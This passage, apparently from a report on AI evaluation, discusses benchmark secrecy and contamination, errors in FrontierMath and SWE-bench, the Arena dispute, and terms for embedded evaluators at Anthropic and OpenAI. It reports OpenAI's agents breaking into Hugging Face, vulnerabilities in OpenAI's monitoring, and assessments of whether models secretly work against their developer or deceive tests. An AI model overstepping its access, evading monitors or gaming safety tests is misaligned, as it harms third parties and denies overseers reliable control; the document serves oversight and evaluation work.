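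Developers can also search their training data for the test, which outsiders can't do. Some test authors make this easier by adding a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that marks a file as test material. The string works only if the developer searches for it and removes the files that contain it.

The case for secrecy is strongest for tests in which a high score means that the model is safe, such as tests of safeguards, because contamination makes the model look safer than it is. A developer that trained its model to refuse a published list of harmful requests might get a perfect score on the list even if the model still answered similar requests. A model that has read about a well-known behaviour test might also recognise it. In a test of dangerous skills, contamination makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the less harmful mistake.

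### Questions that would be dangerous to publish

A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon covers the practical problems that person would face, so its answer key would be useful to them too. A hacking test can carry the same risk if it includes working attacks on software that people still use.

In 2025, SecureBio and its partners tested models on 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and published the scores but not the full set of questions. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, compared with 22% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Most readers have to take this alarming result on trust, because they can't check whether the answers are right or whether the questions suit a model better than a virologist.

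Nathaniel Li and colleagues chose a different compromise in 2024 with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public set of over 3,600 multiple-choice questions. They left out the most sensitive material and asked about closely related knowledge instead. Biology tests that are safer to publish generally reveal less about the danger. Anyone can check this test for errors, but a high score shows only that a model has the background knowledge. A low score is not very reassuring either, because a developer can train a model to forget these particular facts.

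The two reasons for secrecy also last different lengths of time. An owner can publish an arithmetic test after retiring it, but the answers to a biology test may be dangerous for decades.

### Graders that also sell training data

A secret test requires readers to trust whoever runs it. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini warned that some companies running secret tests also sell training data to the developers they grade. Scale AI, for example, launched rankings in 2024 based on questions it kept private, and a developer unhappy with its rank could buy training data elsewhere. This conflict of interest worsened when Meta, whose models Scale ranked, bought 49% of the company.

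Bansal and Maini also described a bias that requires no dishonesty. Suppose the same lawyers write training examples for one developer and mark the answers in a private legal test. The developer's model learns what those lawyers like, such as how cautious an answer should be, and gets good marks for it. An equally good model that learned from other lawyers would do worse. A check for contamination would not detect this bias, because no test questions have leaked.

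This seems plausible for essays and legal advice, where experts judge quality, but much less so for a mathematics problem with one correct answer. The size of the effect is unclear. Experts from an unconnected company could mark the same answers to see whether the ranking changes. Maini has worked for DatologyAI, which helps developers select training data, so he has an interest in this market too.

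Excluding data companies from evaluation altogether would be hard, because they employ many of the experts who can write difficult questions. Scale's arithmetic study is some of the best evidence on contamination, even though the company gains when people distrust public tests.

### FrontierMath's sponsor

FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, shows that secrecy can protect a test but can also hide who commissioned it. Epoch launched the test in November 2024, when no leading model could solve more than 2% of it. The contract required Epoch to get permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the launch but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on the test.

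Epoch named OpenAI as a sponsor but did not explain until January 2025 that OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems and could see most of the solutions. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* had already drawn attention to the arrangement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and a commenter advised Epoch to get that in writing.

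A developer that promises not to train on a test can still benefit from having access to it. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that being able to run the test whenever it likes can help a developer improve its models faster. Its staff can try many changes and keep the ones that raise the score. Competitors couldn't do this with FrontierMath.

Epoch responded by holding some solutions back, but this safeguard came late. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems, which it was still developing. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called Epoch's messages about the held-out set "muddled".

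OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, but when Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025, it got about 10%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Any of these could innocently explain the gap, but outsiders couldn't run the test to find out which was right.

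Epoch has compared how OpenAI's models perform on problems for which OpenAI has the solutions and on problems for which it doesn't. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Model and problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score where Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (28 problems) | 50% (20 problems) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (28 problems) | 55% (20 problems) |
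| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% (237 problems) | 42% (53 problems) |

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* finds no evidence of overfitting in the first row, so GPT-5.2 Pro did not seem to have learned the specific problems OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference for the later model is statistically significant.

Both statements are fair, but the comparison can't rule out a substantial advantage. The 10-point gap in the last row has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the real advantage could be anything from nothing to 25 points. In Tier 4, the held-out problems may be easier, which would hide any benefit OpenAI gets from having the solutions to the rest. Epoch could get a better answer by comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's on both groups of problems. If access helped OpenAI, its models would do better relative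 to the competitor's on the problems whose solutions it has.

Even held-out questions don't stay completely secret, because an evaluator usually has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model. To avoid this, Epoch ran one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on another company's servers. The answer to a secret question may also already be public. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the paper.

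### The errors in FrontierMath

At the launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that mathematicians had reviewed every problem once, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In January 2026, Epoch AI found two faulty Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro and had to raise several models' scores. In May, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

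In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. These made up 42% of the set, about eight times the early estimate of 5%, which qualified people had made in good faith.

Every score rose on the corrected test, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors therefore affected claims about how much AI could do more than claims about which models were better. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reported that models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. The unsolved 43% is almost exactly the share later found to be faulty. The match is partly a coincidence, because models may have solved some of the faulty problems, but Epoch had probably mistaken some flaws in its test for limits of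 AI.

A wrong answer key usually makes a model look less capable, so it does more harm than contamination in a test of dangerous skills. If 42% of a secret biology test had similar errors, a developer might release a model after wrongly concluding that it lacked a dangerous skill.

Epoch deserves credit for looking for the errors and publishing an embarrassing total, but hardly anyone else could have found them. Outsiders can inspect only the 12 problems Epoch has made public, so they have to trust its corrections too.

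Epoch AI has also found a way to avoid secrecy for some mathematics. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a test of 68 problems that a model must solve with proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Nobody has solved these problems, so there are no answers to leak. This approach rarely works for safety evaluations, because no program can determine whether a model's behaviour was deceptive.

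### What publication did for SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified also had many faults, even though anyone could read it. OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked whether the code fixed bugs that the problem didn't describe.

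OpenAI chose these 138 problems because models often failed them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole test. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of all 500. If they were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%, so in that case further gains would have come mostly from memorization.

A 2024 review missed the flaws in SWE-bench Verified, even though three engineers independently checked each of the 1,699 problems from which OpenAI selected the test's 500. OpenAI published its audit 18 months after releasing the test, and Epoch took 19 months to correct FrontierMath. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it soon, partly because checking is tedious and expensive.

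But because the test was public, other people could inspect it. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that models could sometimes find the official fix by searching the later history of the code they were working on. Readers who doubt OpenAI's audit can also check its examples themselves.

There is some reason to doubt OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI had an interest in the outcome. Claude Opus 4.5, a competitor's model, held the top score when OpenAI recommended abandoning the test. But OpenAI had made this version of the test itself and published evidence of contamination in its own model, which makes the audit more believable.

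OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation.

Scale also keeps some SWE-bench Pro tasks private to prevent contamination. The private tasks could easily have the same kinds of faults as the public ones, but OpenAI audited only the public tasks, so its audit doesn't show whether they do. AI has made such audits much cheaper, so more outsiders can now afford to do them, which strengthens the case for openness.

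### The dispute over Arena

Arena combines its public ranking with private tests of unreleased models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of its votes and 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model, while Arena published a score only for the version the developer released. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

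Choosing the highest of 27 scores exaggerates a model's quality, just as choosing the most favorable of several honest evaluators does. The disagreement is mainly about how much. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that a claimed gain of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. It puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect disappears as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of votes, while one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

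LMArena's estimate is reasonable if the versions are equally good. In that case, a rough calculation gives a gain of about 14 points from luck alone, which new votes would remove. But developers test versions that differ, and can pick the one whose style voters like best, an advantage that would remain after new votes. LMArena says that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if Arena's voters want the same things as everyone else.

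Llama 4 is a reason to doubt this. Meta's first entry on Arena was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and it ranked second. When Arena later added the version people could download, it ranked 32nd.

The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address the selective publication of scores. He argued that the unpublished scores would help people judge how good developers are at building useful models. In response to the charge of secrecy, LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could test as many versions as LMArena had room for. However, a reader who knew the policy still couldn't tell how many versions a developer had tested to get a particular score.

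The two sides also argued about who receives Arena's data, which developers can use for training, although their figures nearly agree. LMArena objected to the claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data and put their share at 40.9%. The smaller figure covers only fully open-source models, whose share Singh and colleagues put at 8.9%. They attribute another 29.7% to models whose weights are public but whose training data or code is not, which brings the total to 38.6%. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is sensible for a popular website, but it gives the leading developers more data to learn from.

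How much this material helps is less certain. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test. LMArena correctly points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human votes.

After the paper, LMArena announced that it would mark retired models clearly. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had disappeared from its comparisons, while only 47 were on the official list of retired models. LMArena also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the new score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Waiting for new votes deals with scores that were high by luck, but not with developers choosing the version whose style voters like most, and a developer that tests ten versions avoids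 the label. Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict limit, such as three versions at a time, and for LMArena to publish every score permanently.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after suspecting that Arena showed their model too rarely. The paper discloses this, and it also has co-authors at universities. Arena depended on developers to supply models, and a few months later developers became its paying customers.

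### Which faults secrecy prevents and which it hides

| Fault | Effect of secrecy | Who found or raised it | Their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the test | Prevents most of it, if the developer never gets the answers | OpenAI, for SWE-bench Verified | It made the test and competes on it |
| Wrong answers or faulty scoring | The faults occur either way, but secrecy limits who can find them | Epoch, for FrontierMath; OpenAI, for both SWE-bench tests | Epoch risked its reputation; OpenAI's own models take the tests |
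| One developer's special access | Makes the access more valuable and harder to notice | Forum users, for FrontierMath | Some worried that the test would help OpenAI build stronger models |
| Publishing only the best private score | Hides it | Singh and colleagues, for Arena | Several worked for a competing developer |
| The same people writing training data and tests | Hides it | Bansal and Maini, as a general risk | Maini has worked for a training-data company |

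Almost everyone who found a fault had something to gain or lose, so excluding people with a stake would leave very few checkers. Their interests are less of a problem when others can verify what they say. Cohere competes with larger developers, but its accusations about Arena still led to a useful argument because many of the votes were public and LMArena could dispute particular figures. A competitor making similar accusations about a wholly private ranking would have had much less evidence.

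Keeping questions secret can still be the right choice. A test of safeguards would probably be worse with public questions, since developers could train on them and pass. But most of the secrecy that caused trouble in these cases protected the evaluators or their customers rather than the questions. Epoch could have named its sponsor and described OpenAI's access without revealing any questions, and Arena could have published how many versions each developer tested.

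## Who controls access and publication

Anyone can test a model that is sold to the public, but an outsider needs the developer's permission to study an unreleased model, its training records or the company's internal safeguards. An evaluator that works for free still needs that permission. If METR could lose its access by publishing a harsh report, refusing fees would remove only part of the pressure to be lenient.

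Evaluators given access to a model used to have to keep their findings confidential. METR has said that it did all its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it asked people not to call that work an audit. Evaluators can usually publish something now, but they often still see very little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warned in January that limited access and information and short deadlines can make outside evaluations less rigorous. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

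Embedded evaluation is supposed to address the problem of limited access by letting evaluators work inside the developer, where they can use its internal models and records and talk to its staff. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR piloted the idea in March 2026, when one of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. An embedded evaluator can see much more than an outside evaluator, so it also loses more if the developer withdraws permission.

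### How METR and Redwood wrote the Hugging Face report

The best evidence of influence without payment comes from the investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research did the work at OpenAI's offices. CNBC reported that METR took no payment.

OpenAI's control over access affected how much the investigators could learn. Reuters reports that they first planned to spend two days at OpenAI and eventually spent six, over three visits. For three people, that is at most 18 person-days on site. They noticed gaps in the data, and a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the team had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators,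 wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. With more time, people could have checked more of that output.

OpenAI also redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI ultimately provided. But they also disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

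These statements are consistent, because every finding can stay in a report while the worst one becomes less prominent. Emphasis and tone matter a lot when most people read only a summary or a news story. Outsiders can't tell how much changed without seeing the earlier drafts, and even the investigators may not know what they would have written if they hadn't been worried.

METR and Redwood said they were worried about the whole field, not their own access. If developers stopped inviting evaluators after accidents, the public would learn less about the next accident. An evaluator with no selfish motive would feel this pressure too, perhaps more than one that cared only about money, and no rule on fees or shareholdings would remove it. They deserve credit for disclosing the worry, since other evaluators could easily feel the same pressure and say nothing.

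OpenAI did not shut METR out afterwards. In October METR and Redwood published the vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's monitoring system, and in November OpenAI chose METR for its embedded programme. This counts against the simple version of the claim, that a developer drops an evaluator that embarrasses it.

METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developer's intentions. According to thezvi, it also wanted to analyse internal incidents and used Hugging Face as its example. OpenAI instead limited METR's alignment assessment to a single training run and acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. There is no evidence that it did so because of the Hugging Face report, and security or a shortage of staff time could also explain it. Still, a developer can keep an evaluator away from a subject by leaving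 it out of the next agreement, which attracts far less attention than expelling the evaluator.

### Two pledges, an accord and a consultancy

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, whether or not its competitors did the same. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged employee-like access the same day, and within days OpenAI called for assessors to have "editorial independence". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also records general support from Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

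OpenAI then published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for how they should work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI also said that assessors should control their findings and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information. These two aims conflict whenever a finding rests on sensitive information, so it matters who decides what counts as sensitive.

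The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and leading AI executives signed at the end of September, calls for outside reviews without setting out how they should work. It leaves open how independent the reviewers must be, what they get to see, and whether the public learns anything. A company could probably meet this commitment by hiring a consultancy to write a confidential memo.

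In November OpenAI said its embedded programme supported its commitments under the accord. That is plausible, as thezvi says, but OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much more demanding pledge. A vague public commitment can do some harm if it gives companies an easier standard than the one they had already set themselves.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying for this work directly because it considers the work urgent, though CNBC reports that it thinks pooled or government money should fund it in the long term. Anthropic's other business with Accenture is probably worth more than the fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture professionals, and a joint product to help companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming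 tool. Anthropic called it its largest deployment ever. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers.

Anthropic would hesitate to punish a customer as important as Accenture, so Faculty is less dependent on Anthropic than a small non-profit would be. But Accenture also sells its clients help with using Claude, so a public finding that Claude was unsafe would damage Accenture's business. American rules bar financial auditors from most direct business relationships with their clients, other than buying the clients' products as ordinary consumers, and a joint product would be hard to fit within that exception.

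Accenture has a strong reason to find out about flaws in a model that tens of thousands of its staff use, so the commercial partnership is more likely to affect Faculty's public reports than its private ones. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, it had not yet decided what Faculty could access or how Faculty would report its findings.

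### The dispute over publication rights

In October Reuters reported that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Its sources were two anonymous people familiar with the talks. Both companies objected to the description, but neither reply contradicts much of it.

Anthropic said the description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. However, it confirmed that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while it established a working relationship with them. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, which does not rule out seeking them over parts of the text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information,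 and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in their contracts with suppliers. The clauses do little harm when the supplier sells ordinary goods, but an evaluator's product is information about the developer, much of which is confidential until published.

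Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources. The article had not appeared yet, so it can't fully explain the change, though Anthropic may have known it was coming. METR was also in a strong bargaining position. Amodei had publicly staked his company's reputation on embedded evaluators, and more than 200 researchers had signed the evaluators' letter on minimum conditions. If talks with METR, the best-known evaluator, had failed, Anthropic would have had to explain why.

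On 15 October Anthropic announced an agreement that gave METR most of what Amodei had promised. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

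That last right is new for METR. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that some of the evidence behind the report's claims was not public, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Readers therefore could not tell from the review whether the omission was justified.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have fewer rights. The company is developing three tiers of access:

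- Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports and they can publicly challenge what it removes.
- METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest tier, which combines employee-like access with similar publication rights.

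SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio a non-financial reason to please Anthropic, which must also approve the review it will use to judge SecureBio. It is reasonable to test a new partner before trusting it with secrets, but an evaluator could prove that it can keep secrets without giving the developer a veto over its conclusions. Anthropic could have limited SecureBio's access at first while still letting it publish freely.

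UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. METR has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners, whose findings mostly stay confidential. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Federal rules also require American nuclear plants to give the regulator's inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. METR has similar access at Anthropic, but only as long as Anthropic is willing to grant it.

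### What OpenAI's assessors can see and say

In its 16 November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI offers Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use, such as model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. The exact terms differ for each organisation.

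A team of six from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, whether training encouraged this, and whether OpenAI would notice. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that the team's access is limited to the models, time periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

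Transluce has described its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* outlines a six-week study, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce is accepting no payment, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs. Transluce's staff can see selected internal evaluations, many transcripts, the raw reasoning of a handful of models, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

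| Evaluator and developer | Duration and scope | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Amodei has promised an ongoing arrangement; covers risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged information and model architecture | It can explain and publicly dispute redactions |
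| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months; whether models secretly work against their developer | Agreed models, periods and questions | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase on one large training run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Confidential information, under OpenAI's general practice | Whether OpenAI made major redactions, under the same practice |
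| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected evaluations | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | It can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR takes no fee from Anthropic or OpenAI, yet it has much broader access at Anthropic. This is good evidence that unpaid evaluators still depend on developers. METR draws on the same staff and has the same payment policy with both companies, so the difference must come mainly from what each developer was willing to allow.

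METR's presence at both companies also gives it some leverage, because if either expelled it, everyone could compare that company with its competitor. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and developers can't easily find a substitute with the same reputation, so each side depends on the other. This leverage should protect METR better against public expulsion than against gradually being allowed to study less, and it would do little for an evaluator that few people have heard of.

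Goodfire has a different role from the other three organisations: it will use its tools for examining models' internal workings to monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour, and OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, according to ITPro. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more like technical consulting than an independent check, so it seems misleading to call all four organisations assessors in the same sense.

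Critics mainly complain that none of this is the employee-like access Altman promised. They are right, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

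OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. There is some support for this reply in the plans for 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a follow-up study of about eight weeks that would also look at how test results influence decisions to release a model. This would be much closer to what the critics want, but the details are not final.

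Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI has dictated different terms to each assessor. (It discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Terms can reasonably differ, because someone studying a training run needs different records from someone reviewing a set of tests. The problem is that OpenAI has the final say on each set of terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends that a developer give an evaluator whatever it asks for by default, and refuse only for a specific reason that it shares with the evaluator.

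### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators need to talk to employees because they can rarely learn from documents why a company ignored a warning or which test its staff don't trust. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can speak freely only with OpenAI employees the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people.

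An employee who reported a problem to Apollo would therefore risk OpenAI finding out. That risk would discourage many people even at a company that had always protected employees who report problems, and OpenAI had recently given its employees a reason to worry.

In October CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees the previous week for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. OpenAI disputed his characterisation, saying it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core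 part of its safety work.

thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, and that all three see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all when Altman had already promised continued access.

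Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals without knowing what the employees shared. Both accounts could be true, because a policy on sensitive information might prohibit the kind of conversation an evaluator needs. The three employees also have an obvious reason to think badly of OpenAI, and OpenAI has an obvious reason to defend its decision. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right, because careful employees will say very little to an evaluator as long as they are unsure what they can safely share.

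A company can reduce this uncertainty with clear instructions. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, UA.News reports. The day before its agreement with Anthropic, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Private interviews are more useful than encouragement, because an employee who criticises a manager's decision may not want that manager to know.

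### Protecting secrets without controlling conclusions

Developers have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A competitor could avoid months of failed experiments by learning which training methods work, and an evaluator who moved to that competitor could pass this on without taking any files. Evaluators can also be easier to attack than the companies they study. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models earlier in the year and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that works inside several developers will become a more attractive target. Publishing a weakness in a company's monitoring before the company can fix it would also help anyone who wanted to exploit it.

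The risk of lawsuits is a less persuasive reason. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors, and described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A developer in that position will naturally worry about what an evaluator might write. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests agreeing in advance on procedures for redactions and court-compelled disclosures, which seems fair. But evidence of wrongdoing is not a trade secret, and hiding it would defeat much of the purpose of having evaluators.

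A useful test of a contract term is whether it would let a developer suppress an unfavourable finding without readers noticing. Terms that make staff wait before joining a rival or stop them from taking material off the premises pass this test, as does a short delay for repairs if it has a fixed limit. Security vetting of staff passes only if the developer has to give a reason for rejecting someone, since it could otherwise keep out the toughest critics. These terms control who handles information and when it comes out, but leave the evaluator free to decide what it means.

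The effect of a redaction right depends on how broad it is. Anthropic's list of protected categories is fairly specific, though "legally privileged" could become a loophole, because companies often have lawyers direct incident investigations, partly to keep the results privileged. OpenAI's right to request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information" from Transluce's report is much broader, since nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. Transluce keeps editorial control and can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, which limits the harm. A stronger agreement would also let Transluce publish OpenAI's stated reason for each redaction.

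The ban on publishing Transluce's results on internal-only models is harder to justify. A company uses these models before anyone outside has tested them, and the ban covers both favourable and unfavourable results, even those that reveal no trade secret. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone other than the company's managers will see them. OpenAI could protect its plans just as well by letting Transluce publish its conclusions without naming or describing the model.

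Requiring approval before publication clearly fails the test. A developer can use it to block a report or delay it until the model is on sale, and the public may never learn that the report existed. Reuters says the companies and evaluators also discussed having company staff watch evaluators as they work. This would protect secrets but make candid interviews almost impossible. It would be reasonable when evaluators have access to valuable code, but not when they are interviewing employees.

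The most useful protection against a gradual loss of access may be Transluce's plan to report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. This places almost no burden on OpenAI and doesn't require revealing any secrets. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare which subjects each developer closed to evaluators. A developer could still end an arrangement or decline to renew it. To weaken that threat, developers could agree to a minimum term of, say, two years, publicly explain any early termination, and let the evaluator publish what it had already found.

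## How outsiders can check a confidential method

Readers of such a log would learn what an evaluator couldn't see, but not whether it properly tested what it could see. They also can't read a private test's questions or try them on another model. Other industries have used private methods for decades, and several of their checks could work for AI evaluation, though each covers only part of the problem.

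### Audits of Nielsen's ratings

Nielsen estimates how many people watch American television programmes, and broadcasters and advertisers use its figures when they agree on prices. It keeps much of its method private. The Media Rating Council (MRC), a non-profit that grew out of congressional hearings in the 1960s, audits Nielsen and similar companies. Its head explained the process to Congress in *Written Testimony of George W. Ivie* (2009):

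1. A ratings company volunteers for a yearly audit and pays for it, but the MRC hires the accounting firm.
2. The auditors examine how the company recruits households, checks its meters, processes the data and calculates ratings. Their report can run to 400 pages.
3. A committee of MRC members reads the report under a non-disclosure agreement, considers the company's comments and votes on accreditation. The MRC's board makes the final decision.

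The members are broadcasters, advertisers and other users of ratings. In 2009 there were about 115 of them, and most paid $12,500 a year. Companies that produce ratings could not join. An audit can cost a large company hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to PPC Land, but the company can't reward a lenient auditor with more work.

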